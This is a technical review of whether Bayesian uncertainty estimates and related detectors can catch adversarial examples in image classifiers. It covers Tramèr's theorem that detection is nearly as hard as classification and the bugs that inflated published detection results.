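Better inference didn't help among the three approximations. Under PGD+, the function-space method scored lowest on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, and dropout scored highest. Feng and colleagues wrote that function-space inference was more robust than the other two on the larger ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10 under PGD+, however, the three scores are within half a point of each other, which is less than the margin of error for the parameter-space method.

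In the same study, Feng and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on pictures of clothing, about which a good model should be highly uncertain, and then altered the pictures to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84, and function-space inference was marginally the best. Under PGD, function-space inference was the worst at 15.5, almost exactly the lowest possible score, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47.2, dropout 20.0 and parameter-space inference 18.0.

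It is hard to say how an exact posterior would perform. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approaches it only in the long run, and Feng and colleagues used a short run, discarding the first 100 draws and keeping the next 100. Their network had about 100,000 parameters and was trained on 10,000 MNIST images. The run may well have stayed within one group of similar weight settings, and a longer one might have produced more varied networks and a better detector. They also report about 96% accuracy for this setup but 99.3% in their main results, so it is unclear whether both figures refer to the same network.

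However, Feng and colleagues did not try to optimise the attack once it had broken the models, so a stronger one could lower the score of 60.2. It is reasonable to conclude that a much more faithful posterior can make the attack harder, but nobody has shown that it works as a defence on anything more difficult than MNIST. An engineer choosing among computationally practical approximations has no reason to expect the most sophisticated one to resist the attack best.

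Newer attacks don't change this conclusion. Arce and colleagues lowered the entropy of variational networks with the method that lets an attacker choose the whole prediction, although they found lowering it harder than raising it.

### Uncertainty from a single pass

Some researchers trained one network to output its own uncertainty instead of sampling networks. These models predict a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class k, which can be read as the evidence for that class. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of these numbers over all classes.

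The total α₀ distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance. With two classes, evidence of (1, 1) and evidence of (100, 100) both give each class a probability of 0.5. With (1, 1), almost any probabilities are plausible, and the mutual information is 0.193. With (100, 100), only probabilities close to 0.5 are plausible, and the mutual information is 0.0025.

Early results with these models were encouraging. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning*, reported "endurance against adversarial perturbations". Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, went further and trained their model to be uncertain about adversarial examples.

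But an attacker can produce the same wrong answer with very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the evidence for two classes is (100, 1) and the first class is correct. Lowering the first number to 0.01 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 but leaves a total of only 1.01, so the detector would flag the input. Raising the second number to 10,000 gives the same probability with a total of 10,100, so the prediction would look very certain. Either change works for an attacker who only needs the wrong label, but one who knows about the detector would choose the second.

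Some versions of the model rule out the first outcome by requiring at least one unit of evidence for every class. With ten classes, a wrong class can reach a probability of 0.99 only if the other nine, which have at least 9 units between them, hold at most 1% of the total. The total, α₀, must therefore be at least 900, so a model this confident in a wrong answer must also assign a large amount of evidence to it.

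Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four such models, all of which gave reliable uncertainty on unaltered images:

- Prior Networks learn from an extra set of unfamiliar images on which they should report little evidence.
- Evidential Networks learn by reducing the squared error of the predicted probabilities.
- Distilled ensembles learn to reproduce the varied predictions of several networks, five in this test.
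- Posterior Networks estimate how densely the training data surround an input and base the evidence on that.

The detector used differential entropy, which is high when the Dirichlet distribution is spread over many possible probabilities. Kopetzki and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which compares the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. With equal numbers of normal and attacked inputs, guessing scores 50 and the worst possible ranking scores 100(1 − log 2) = 30.7. On CIFAR-10, PGD attacks with an L2 budget gave these results:

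| Model | Accuracy, budget 1 | Detection, budget 0.2 | Detection, budget 1 | Detection, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 37.9% | 56.0 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Evidential Network | 2.7% | 46.9 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 1.5% | 60.5 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Posterior Network | 2.2% | 66.9 | 32.9 | 31.2 |

On CIFAR-10, larger changes were harder to detect, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. Kopetzki and colleagues had expected the opposite, because larger changes take the image further from the data. With the largest budget, two of the models came within a point of the worst possible ranking. The paper prints identical CIFAR-10 figures for α₀ and differential entropy, which may be a copying error, but the results for mutual information were similar for three of the models. The Posterior Network was the exception. Its score with mutual information rose to 80.7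 at a budget of 4, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that no measure worked, though an attack aimed at mutual information might remove this advantage.

Detection also worked better on MNIST. At a budget of 4, PGD reduced the distilled ensemble's accuracy to 0.2%, yet the detector scored 86.3. The Prior Network's best score, 97.1, is less impressive because it came at a budget of 0.5, when the network still classified 97.4% of the images correctly, so hardly any were adversarial examples.

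On measurements from electric motors, the Posterior Network had a near-perfect detection score of 99.0, again at a budget of 4. At a budget of 0.5, the detection score was only 36.9, and the model's accuracy was already down to 4.0%. An attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, so whenever detection improves as the budget grows, the attack is making changes that a sensible attacker would avoid.

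Ordinary adversarial training made the labels more robust but did not make these attacks easier to detect. In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues reported that adversarial training had only a minor effect on robustness, whereas median smoothing improved it significantly. Median smoothing takes the median of the outputs for many copies of the input, each with random noise added, so a small region of low uncertainty has less influence.

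### Networks with different training

An ensemble can be more varied than the networks sampled from one dropout model. In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) increased this variety on purpose. They noticed that FGSM tends to push examples of each class towards a few other classes, so for each class they trained one specialist on the classes it was most often confused with and another on all the rest. With ten classes, this gives 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on every class makes 21 members.

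Exactly ten specialists can vote for each class, so a class can receive at most 11 votes. If a class gets all 11, the system uses only those networks for its prediction. Otherwise it averages all 21. Ten of them can't vote for any given class, so the average probability of a class is then at most 11/21, or 0.52. Disagreement therefore produces low confidence, and the defender can reject the input.

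The attacker has to win all 11 votes. He and colleagues did this for every MNIST image they tried, with 81% more distortion than for a single network (see the previous section). They did not try the attack on CIFAR-10 because the proposed networks were so inaccurate that the ensemble had low confidence even on normal images.

Three years later, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) still argued that fooling all the relevant specialists at once is hard, because their gradients point in different directions and adding them may increase the disagreement instead of producing a common mistake. This fairly describes an attack that simply adds the gradients, but not one with a capped loss like Carlini and Wagner's.

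A simple calculation shows how much variety can achieve. Suppose each of M networks, attacked alone, needs a change of length 1, and the best directions for any two of them have a cosine similarity of ρ. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the logits change linearly with the input, the shortest change that fools all of them has length

1 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

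Five networks with a similarity of 0.5 require a change only 1.29 times as long as a single network does. Adding more networks with the same similarity can never raise this ratio above 1.41, and 100 networks with nothing in common would raise it only to 10. For the 11 voters in He and colleagues' attack, a similarity of about 0.24 would account for the extra 81%.

Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest that adding networks soon stops helping unless the defender also makes them less alike, which is difficult when all of them must classify the same images correctly. Similarly, a more varied posterior could make Hamiltonian Monte Carlo harder to attack without making it secure. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed an average L2 distortion of only 0.21 to fool an ordinary classifier, while the usual L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale allows an L2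 distortion of up to 1.74.

Some detectors create disagreement by changing the input instead of the network. Feature squeezing runs the same classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. He and colleagues again found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average distortion of 0.60, and the largest difference between their three predictions averaged 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original images. A defender looking for disagreement would therefore have found the adversarial images less suspicious than the originals.

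The best recent evidence for varied ensembles comes from *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which defends networks that locate objects in self-driving cars' camera images against printed patches, such as one that hides a stop sign. For every video frame, the system creates ten networks by turning random noise into small changes to a base network's weights, and it transforms the image differently for each network. It uses disagreement between the networks to recover objects that some of them missed, not to reject the image.

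Wu and colleagues report that in their strongest test, where the attacker knew everything except the random noise, the attacker gained nothing by also targeting the disagreement between networks. Hiding the noise can't fully explain this, because the attacker can generate similar networks from other noise, just as Carlini and Wagner drew their own dropout patterns. The physical setting probably matters too, since a patch covers a limited area and has to work from many distances and angles. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can alter every pixel. Running ten networks also reduced the speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4.

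### Training the estimate to notice attacks

Other researchers have stopped relying on accurate Bayesian inference alone. In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) convert the last few layers of an existing network into a Bayesian module, then fine-tune it on randomly perturbed images, training it to be highly uncertain about them. They acknowledge that this moves the result slightly away from the true posterior, but say it greatly improves detection, because purely Bayesian uncertainty may not detect adversarial examples.

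That conflicts with the defenders' original reply. If dropout failed only because it approximated the posterior poorly, moving further from the posterior should make detection worse. But LiBRe's gains are on attacks that other researchers had already published, and Feng and colleagues did not test it because it departs from standard Bayesian inference. Training on random perturbations also covers few of the directions that an attacker can search deliberately.

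The underlying problem persists in much larger models such as CLIP. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP's predicted labels with the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of just 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, CLIP was often less uncertain about the attacked images than about the originals. The trend was the same on several other datasets.

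Lu and colleagues treat CLIP's outputs as the evidence of a Dirichlet distribution, then fine-tune the image network on adversarial examples so that its evidence on an attacked image stays close to its evidence on the original. The improvement comes from the fine-tuning. The Dirichlet step alone doesn't make the model harder to fool, since with a suitable setting it gives exactly the same probabilities as before. After fine-tuning, the model was more uncertain about attacked images than about normal ones. Lu and colleagues showed this with attacks on the label, which leaves open how the model would respond to an attacker who also tries to increase the evidence.

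*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) used PGD+ to test Bayesian networks on MNIST. The undefended network deteriorated rapidly. Training against a mixture of attackers helped, but the defender had to assume which attacks to expect, and models trained only on adversarial examples did badly. The resistance came from training against attacks, which engineers can also do with non-Bayesian networks.

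Zhou and colleagues' 2026 method, which withstood an adaptive attack, instead compares a batch of inputs with a reference set of normal images and raises an alarm if the spread of the batch's features is unusually large or small. An attacker therefore can't escape detection simply by making every image look exceptionally certain. With a perturbation budget of 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, the method detected nearly every batch of ten adversarial images. But it works only on whole batches, so it doesn't identify which image to reject, and a harmless change in the kind of images arriving can also set it off.

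## What does theory say about detecting adversarial examples?

Experiments can show that a particular Bayesian network fails to detect attacks, but not whether a better one would succeed. Two theorems address that question. In 2018, Gal and Smith proved that a model with ideal uncertainty has no adversarial examples. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a reliable detector could, in principle, use it to build a classifier that resists attacks half as large. The theorems are compatible, because Gal and Smith describe how an ideal model would behave, while Tramèr's result suggests that such a model would be very hard to obtain.

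### Two conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it, for example with a probability above 0.9. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.7 doesn't count, because the defender can reject it. Their theorem is therefore about a classifier and a detector working together. For two classes, it requires the following:

1. The model gives every training image its correct label with probability 1. Its predictions also stay the same under every transformation that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit slightly to the left.
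2. Mutual information is high for every input outside small balls around the training images and their transformed copies. "High" means above 0.325 nats, the entropy of a prediction that gives the two classes 0.9 and 0.1.

They also assume that no training image has two labels and that the predicted probability changes continuously with the input.

The proof uses continuity to show that each training image has a ball around it in which the correct class keeps a probability above 0.9, so the model labels any input in the ball correctly. Outside the balls, mutual information is above 0.325. Entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it is also above 0.325, which with two classes means that each class has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The model therefore either labels an input correctly or is uncertain about it.

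The requirement about transformations rules out a useless solution, a model that rejects everything except its own training images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a dataset by Gilmer and colleagues of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still had adversarial examples on the spheres, so an attack doesn't always have to leave the manifold. An ideal Bayesian network without built-in rotational symmetry would have no adversarial examples, but it would reject almost every point it had not seen. With the symmetry built in, it could classify all the other points after training on one from each sphere.

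The argument depends mainly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove any network satisfies it. No continuous model with two classes can satisfy it as literally stated. At the outer edge of the balls, continuity keeps the probability of one class at 0.9 or more, so the entropy is at most 0.325 and mutual information can't exceed that. One can repair the condition by letting each ball extend as far as the label stays correct and requiring high uncertainty only beyond it. Uncertainty must then rise before the prediction becomes confidently wrong, and it must stay high until the input is close to a genuine image of the other class.

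Gal and Smith concluded that practical networks don't meet the condition that uncertainty rise fast enough away from the training data. Convolutional networks are usually confident about normal test images, which suggests that they have learned enough of the relevant transformations. But approximate inference can leave holes, which are regions away from the data where uncertainty stays low, as it does with dropout. Exact inference alone would not guarantee success, because even a Gaussian process can become uncertain too slowly.

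### Near-ideal inference on synthetic digits

To test these ideas, Gal and Smith needed images whose distance from the data they could measure. They reused the autoencoder behind their map of dropout uncertainty, placed a small bell-shaped distribution around each compressed image of a 0, 1 or 4, and drew 5,000 new images from the result. Every image in this dataset, called Manifold MNIST, has a known probability density.

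When they attacked an ordinary network, the density of the images fell, even while the images still resembled the originals. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the Bayesian network's mutual information was strongly correlated with density, as the off-manifold argument predicts. They then ran the momentum iterative method against both networks, drawing a new sampled network for each gradient step in the Bayesian case. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size:

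| Network | Budget (scale 0 to 1) | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against the Bayesian network and left it uncertain. At the larger budget, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and almost completely certain.

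This is good evidence that the inference method matters, but weaker evidence for a defence. Noise at the larger budget changed the Bayesian network's label in 23% of cases and the ordinary network's in 3%, so the small gap between attack and noise partly reflects the Bayesian network's sensitivity to noise. The attacker also tried only to change the label. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did less well in Feng and colleagues' later tests, where the attacks also targeted the entropy.

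### From a detector to a classifier

Under Tramèr's strict definition, a detector is robust on a normal image if it labels the image correctly and, for every change within the budget ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust. For a classifier that can't reject inputs, robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly after every allowed change.

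Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy of 90% at distance ε. The theorem states that one can use it to build a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 90% at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
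3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a normal image x on which the detector is robust, and let the attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct by assumption. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that can be from the original:

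d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because two flipped bits never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In this comparison, a normal image is like a valid message, and an adversarial change is like the noise that flips bits.

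The same reasoning applies to an ideal Bayesian network. If it rejected every dangerous input around a normal image, one could classify a rejected image by finding a nearby image that the network was certain about and copying its label. Uncertainty estimates this good would therefore be a large advance in robust classification, which researchers have pursued directly for years with limited success.

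### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse of the theorem by turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any other input within ε/2 differently. Suppose an attacker moves a normal image x by ε to an input that the detector accepts with a wrong label. The halfway point is within ε/2 of both inputs. The classifier must give it the same wrong label, or the detector would have rejected the altered input, but this contradicts the assumption that the classifier is robust at ε/2 around x.

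In theory, the factor of two can give a detector much higher robust accuracy than a classifier. In Tramèr's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 66% at an L2 budget of 0.85, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. The construction would turn it into a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 66% at a budget of 1.7, where the classifier alone would get between 10% and 30%. However, this detector may reject or mislabel up to 34% of normal images, because it rejects any that are too close to a decision boundary.

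Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, generalised this result for two classes. Their detector rejects inputs within δε of the decision boundary, where δ is a fraction the defender chooses. They also let the defender insist that the detector accept and correctly label every change smaller than αε. The original classifier must then be robust at

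max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this is ε/2, the same as in Tramèr's theorem. If the defender wants correct labels for all changes up to half the budget, α is 1/2, and the best choice is δ = 1/4. The classifier then must be robust at 3ε/4, so much of the advantage disappears. They proved that no construction can improve on this bound in general.

Requiring correct labels is reasonable because Tramèr's measure does not count rejecting an altered image as an error. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, a defence that trains a network to be unconfident about adversarial examples, on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.4, and it had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But changes of at most 0.02 were enough to make it reject 99.3% of the test images, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working could have done so easily.

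Chen and colleagues also built a practical version of the converse construction. It runs ten steps of PGD to look for a nearby input with a different label, instead of checking every nearby input. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, its robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% under adaptive attacks. A network with the same kind of adversarial training that rejected low-confidence inputs reached 50.0%. Chen and colleagues searched only about 1.4 from each input, not the 4 that Tramèr's construction would use, to limit rejections to about 5% of the normal images that the network labelled correctly.

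### Testing published results against the theorem

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published detection results were plausible. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or their tests missed attacks that would have worked.

The check covered 14 detectors. Where the designers had not reported robust accuracy, Tramèr subtracted three error rates from 100%: the classifier's errors on normal images, the false positive rate and the share of attacks that the detector missed. This probably understates the designers' results, because it can count the same image twice. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, had error rates of 5%, 20% and 19%. Its robust accuracy was therefore at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4.0, compared with 10% for the best classifier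 at half that budget.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than the state of the art. The examples below include Feinman et al.'s detector, which combines dropout variance with density. The other CIFAR-10 detectors are by Lee et al. (2018), Li et al. (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), Miller et al. (2019), Roth et al. (2019) and Yin et al. (2020), and the ImageNet detector is by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). L-infinity budgets are on a scale of 0 to 255.

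| Detector | Norm and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 4 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | L-infinity, 20 | at least 81% | 59% |
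| Li and colleagues | L-infinity, 26 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | L-infinity, 8 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (ImageNet) | L-infinity, 10 | at least 76% | 30% |

Feinman and colleagues' result is only mildly suspicious, since it exceeds the best classifier by seven percentage points. The 45-point gap for Miller and colleagues' detector would be a remarkable advance if it were real. Roth and colleagues' result passes the check, but it could still be wrong, because the theorem can only flag results that are too good.

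An MNIST result from Raghuram and colleagues, at least 74% at an L2 budget of 8.9, fails for a simpler reason. That budget is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can usually substitute a genuine picture of a different digit.

### Robust classification in 2026

The 2022 benchmarks are old enough that better classifiers could have made some of these results plausible. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack. The best robust accuracies were:

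- 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8
- 87.3% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5
- 62.1% on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4

These budgets differ from the ones in Tramèr's comparison, but all five results still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard. A classifier can't be more accurate under a larger budget than under a smaller one, so none of the listed models can exceed 75.3% at budgets of 10 or 13, where the results of Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues imply 81% and 80%, respectively. Similarly, Yin and colleagues' 90% at 0.85 exceeds the 87.3% at 0.5, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's 76% at 5 exceeds the 62.1% at 4. Ma and Liu's 96% on CIFAR-10 exceeds even the best accuracy of any L-infinity leaderboard model on unaltered images, about 95.2%.

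The leaderboard has no figures at the budgets needed to check the other two suspicious results in the table. Newer classifiers may have closed the seven-point gap for Feinman and colleagues' detector, but they are much less likely to have reached the 75% that Miller and colleagues' results imply at a budget of 1.45. To reach it, the best listed model could lose no more than 12 points as the budget grew from 0.5 to 1.45, while the classifier in Tramèr's comparison lost 36 points between 0.85 and 1.45.

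At least one comparison has probably reversed since 2022. Ma and Liu's ImageNet detection result implied a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1, when the best classifier reached 55%. A classifier now reaches 62.1% at a budget of 4, so it could well exceed 68% at a budget of 1. The check still raises doubts about most of the results it can cover, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted classifiers may be better.

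### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget succeeds on a given image. Comparing certified defences therefore avoids the problem of weak tests, which can miss successful attacks.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes a certified detector, published by Sheikholeslami and colleagues in 2021, that adds an "abstain" class to the network. Certification requires a proof that, for every allowed change to the input, either the correct class or the abstain class scores at least as high as each wrong class.

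Checking every possible change to an image is impossible, so the method tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the attacker can move both inputs anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the final scores. The true scores always fall within these limits, but the limits are often too wide because the calculation treats the values in each layer as if they could all reach their extremes independently. The method may therefore fail to certify an image even when no attack can change its classification.

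Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) on CIFAR-10. The detector had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at a budget of 8, while the classifier had 39% at a budget of 4. At twice those budgets, the accuracies were 32% and 33%. These results closely match the theorem's factor of two.

The agreement between the figures shows that, with the methods of the time, certified detection was about as far ahead of certified classification as the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, which needs no experimental support. The figures also didn't have to match, because the theorem allows the converted classifier or detector unlimited computing time. Tramèr notes that unlimited time clearly helps with certification, since one could in principle check every possible change to an image.

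### Where the theorem stops applying

Tramèr's theorem holds for any detector, but using it to judge published results requires further assumptions. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as if they described the worst case. An implausible figure therefore indicates that the tests were too weak, but it doesn't show how to defeat the detector. Applying the theorem also requires error rates at a particular threshold, so it can't be used to assess detectors whose designers reported only a ROC-AUC.

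The most debatable assumption concerns computing time, because the new classifier has to search for an accepted input near each rejected one, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. A defender could therefore argue that good detectors are feasible even though equally good classifiers are not. Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The construction needs no extra data, so a good detector would still be a surprising way around that limit.

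This is a reasonable argument about image classification, but it can't hold for every task. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that has a very robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if a standard cryptographic assumption is true. Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for such a task, because the classifier built from the detector would be inefficient and so wouldn't contradict their result.

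Later work takes computing power into account directly. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider attackers who can send any inputs, not just slightly altered ones. They measure each side's computing power by the size of the circuit it uses. For every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn, they prove that at least one of the following exists:

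- an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, using inputs that those defenders can hardly tell from normal ones
- a defence of size about S that either answers mostly correctly or flags attacks at a different rate from normal inputs, against every attacker much smaller than √S

The winning side may thus need roughly the square of its opponent's computing power. The guarantees are also weak. With one choice of constants, the defence may have an error rate of up to 54%, or its flagging rates may differ by as little as 0.1 percentage points. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for a task such as recognising photographs.

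Generative tasks differ from classification because a question can have many valid answers. With only a few possible labels, a system that can check answers can also produce them by trying each label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that this equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to answer it correctly. Gluch and colleagues likewise construct generative tasks for which, under cryptographic assumptions, computing more after seeing the input defeats attackers that no fixed model can withstand. Extra computation at that stage can therefore improve robustness in principle, which Tramèr considered unlikely for image classifiers. But these tasks were designed for the proof, and nobody has shown that image classification behaves the same way.

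The theorem also requires a measure of distortion that satisfies the triangle inequality. The L2 and L-infinity norms satisfy it, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. For example, two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't combine into one patch of twice the size. Tramèr's argument therefore doesn't apply to defences against printed patches, such as Wu and colleagues' system.

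## Why did published tests overstate the detectors?

Tramèr's theorem can show that a detection result is implausible, but not what went wrong in the experiment. To find out for Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues re-examined the released code of four papers from 2018 to 2022 that had reported resistance to attacks. The code for all four contained errors that weakened the attack, and the code for one also contained errors that made the detector look better than it was. When Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the reported resistance disappeared.

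The networks in those papers are small and long out of date, but the same mistakes can occur with any model that averages probabilities. These mistakes are easy to miss because a bug that weakens the attack improves the defender's result, and researchers are less likely to look for a bug when an experiment turns out as they hoped.

### Leaked statistics and ruined images

Of the four papers, only Smith and Gal's was about detection. It reported an ROC-AUC of up to 0.73 for mutual information on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found two faults in how the code handled the images.

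The first involved batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each feature by its mean and spread. During training, the layer computes these from the current batch of images. For testing, engineers switch it to fixed values stored during training, so that the result for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch. Smith and Gal's code left the layers in training mode and ran the normal, noisy and adversarial images separately.

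Suppose a feature averages 3 on normal images and 5 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An image with a value of 5 is normalized to 2 in a batch of normal images but to 0 in a batch of adversarial ones. The network's output therefore depends on which group the image came from, which a real detector wouldn't know.

The other fault was in how the code made noisy images. Pixel values ran from about −104 to 131, but after adding noise, the program clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the picture, so the noisy images all looked much alike, and the network's mutual information on them was very low. Smith and Gal counted noisy copies as normal images, so accepting them counted as a correct result for the detector.

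This fault alone could produce a score like the published one. Suppose half the normal images are ruined and always have lower uncertainty than the adversarial images, while the detector does no better than chance on the other half. The ROC-AUC is then the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. When Feng and colleagues repaired the batch normalisation, the distortion from the noisy images became even larger.

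Feng and colleagues then corrected all the errors and repeated the test with a ten-step attack and the original budget of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. As the detector rejected more images, accuracy on the rest stayed flat or fell, so rejecting images at random would have worked at least as well. Mutual information had no advantage over entropy. TransferPGD+, which also targets the uncertainty, reduced the model's accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. Because Feng and colleagues reported selective accuracy instead of ROC-AUC, their corrected results can't be compared directly with the ROC-AUC of 0.73.

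### Softmax applied twice

The code for all four papers also applied the softmax function twice. Attack software written for ordinary networks takes logits as input and applies softmax to them. A Bayesian network outputs the average of its sampled networks' softmax probabilities, so the software applies softmax a second time.

Applying softmax a second time flattens the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the correct class becomes 0.23. If the network is certain of a wrong class, the correct class still gets 0.085. The loss can therefore only range from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas cross-entropy computed with a single softmax starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

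The damage depends on the attack. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so changing the scale of the loss doesn't affect them. With two classes, both versions of the loss fall whenever the probability of the correct class rises, so these attacks take the same steps with either, apart from rounding. Smith and Gal's test had two classes, so the image faults probably distorted its results more than the loss did.

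With more classes, the second softmax can also change the direction of the attack. It makes the gradient vanish whenever the network is nearly certain, even of a wrong answer, so an attacker who has changed the label gets little guidance on how to push the image further.

### Attacks that did nothing

The largest corrections were to results by Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022). They had reported that Bayesian networks trained on MNIST keep classifying images correctly under attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD:

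| Network | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Parameter-space variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Parameter-space variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The reported figures already gave reason to doubt the attacks. PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM to both networks, although PGD takes many steps and FGSM only one, so PGD should do at least as much damage within the same perturbation budget. In the new test, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network classified 95.9% of unaltered images correctly, so its reported accuracy under attack was what we would expect if the attack had had no effect.

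FGSM probably left many images unchanged. The networks produced very large logits, and the resulting numerical errors made the gradient exactly zero for a large share of the images. For example, if the logits of two classes differ by 200, the less likely class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic can't store a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixels stay the same.

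Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. In the example, this reduces the gap from 200 to 2, which gives the less likely class a probability of 0.12 and makes the gradient usable again.

Obfuscated gradients, a term Feng and colleagues take from Athalye and colleagues (2018), are gradients that are zero or too uninformative to guide an attack. They don't protect a model, because adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them by rescaling the logits, choosing a different loss, or attacking a similar network and transferring the results.

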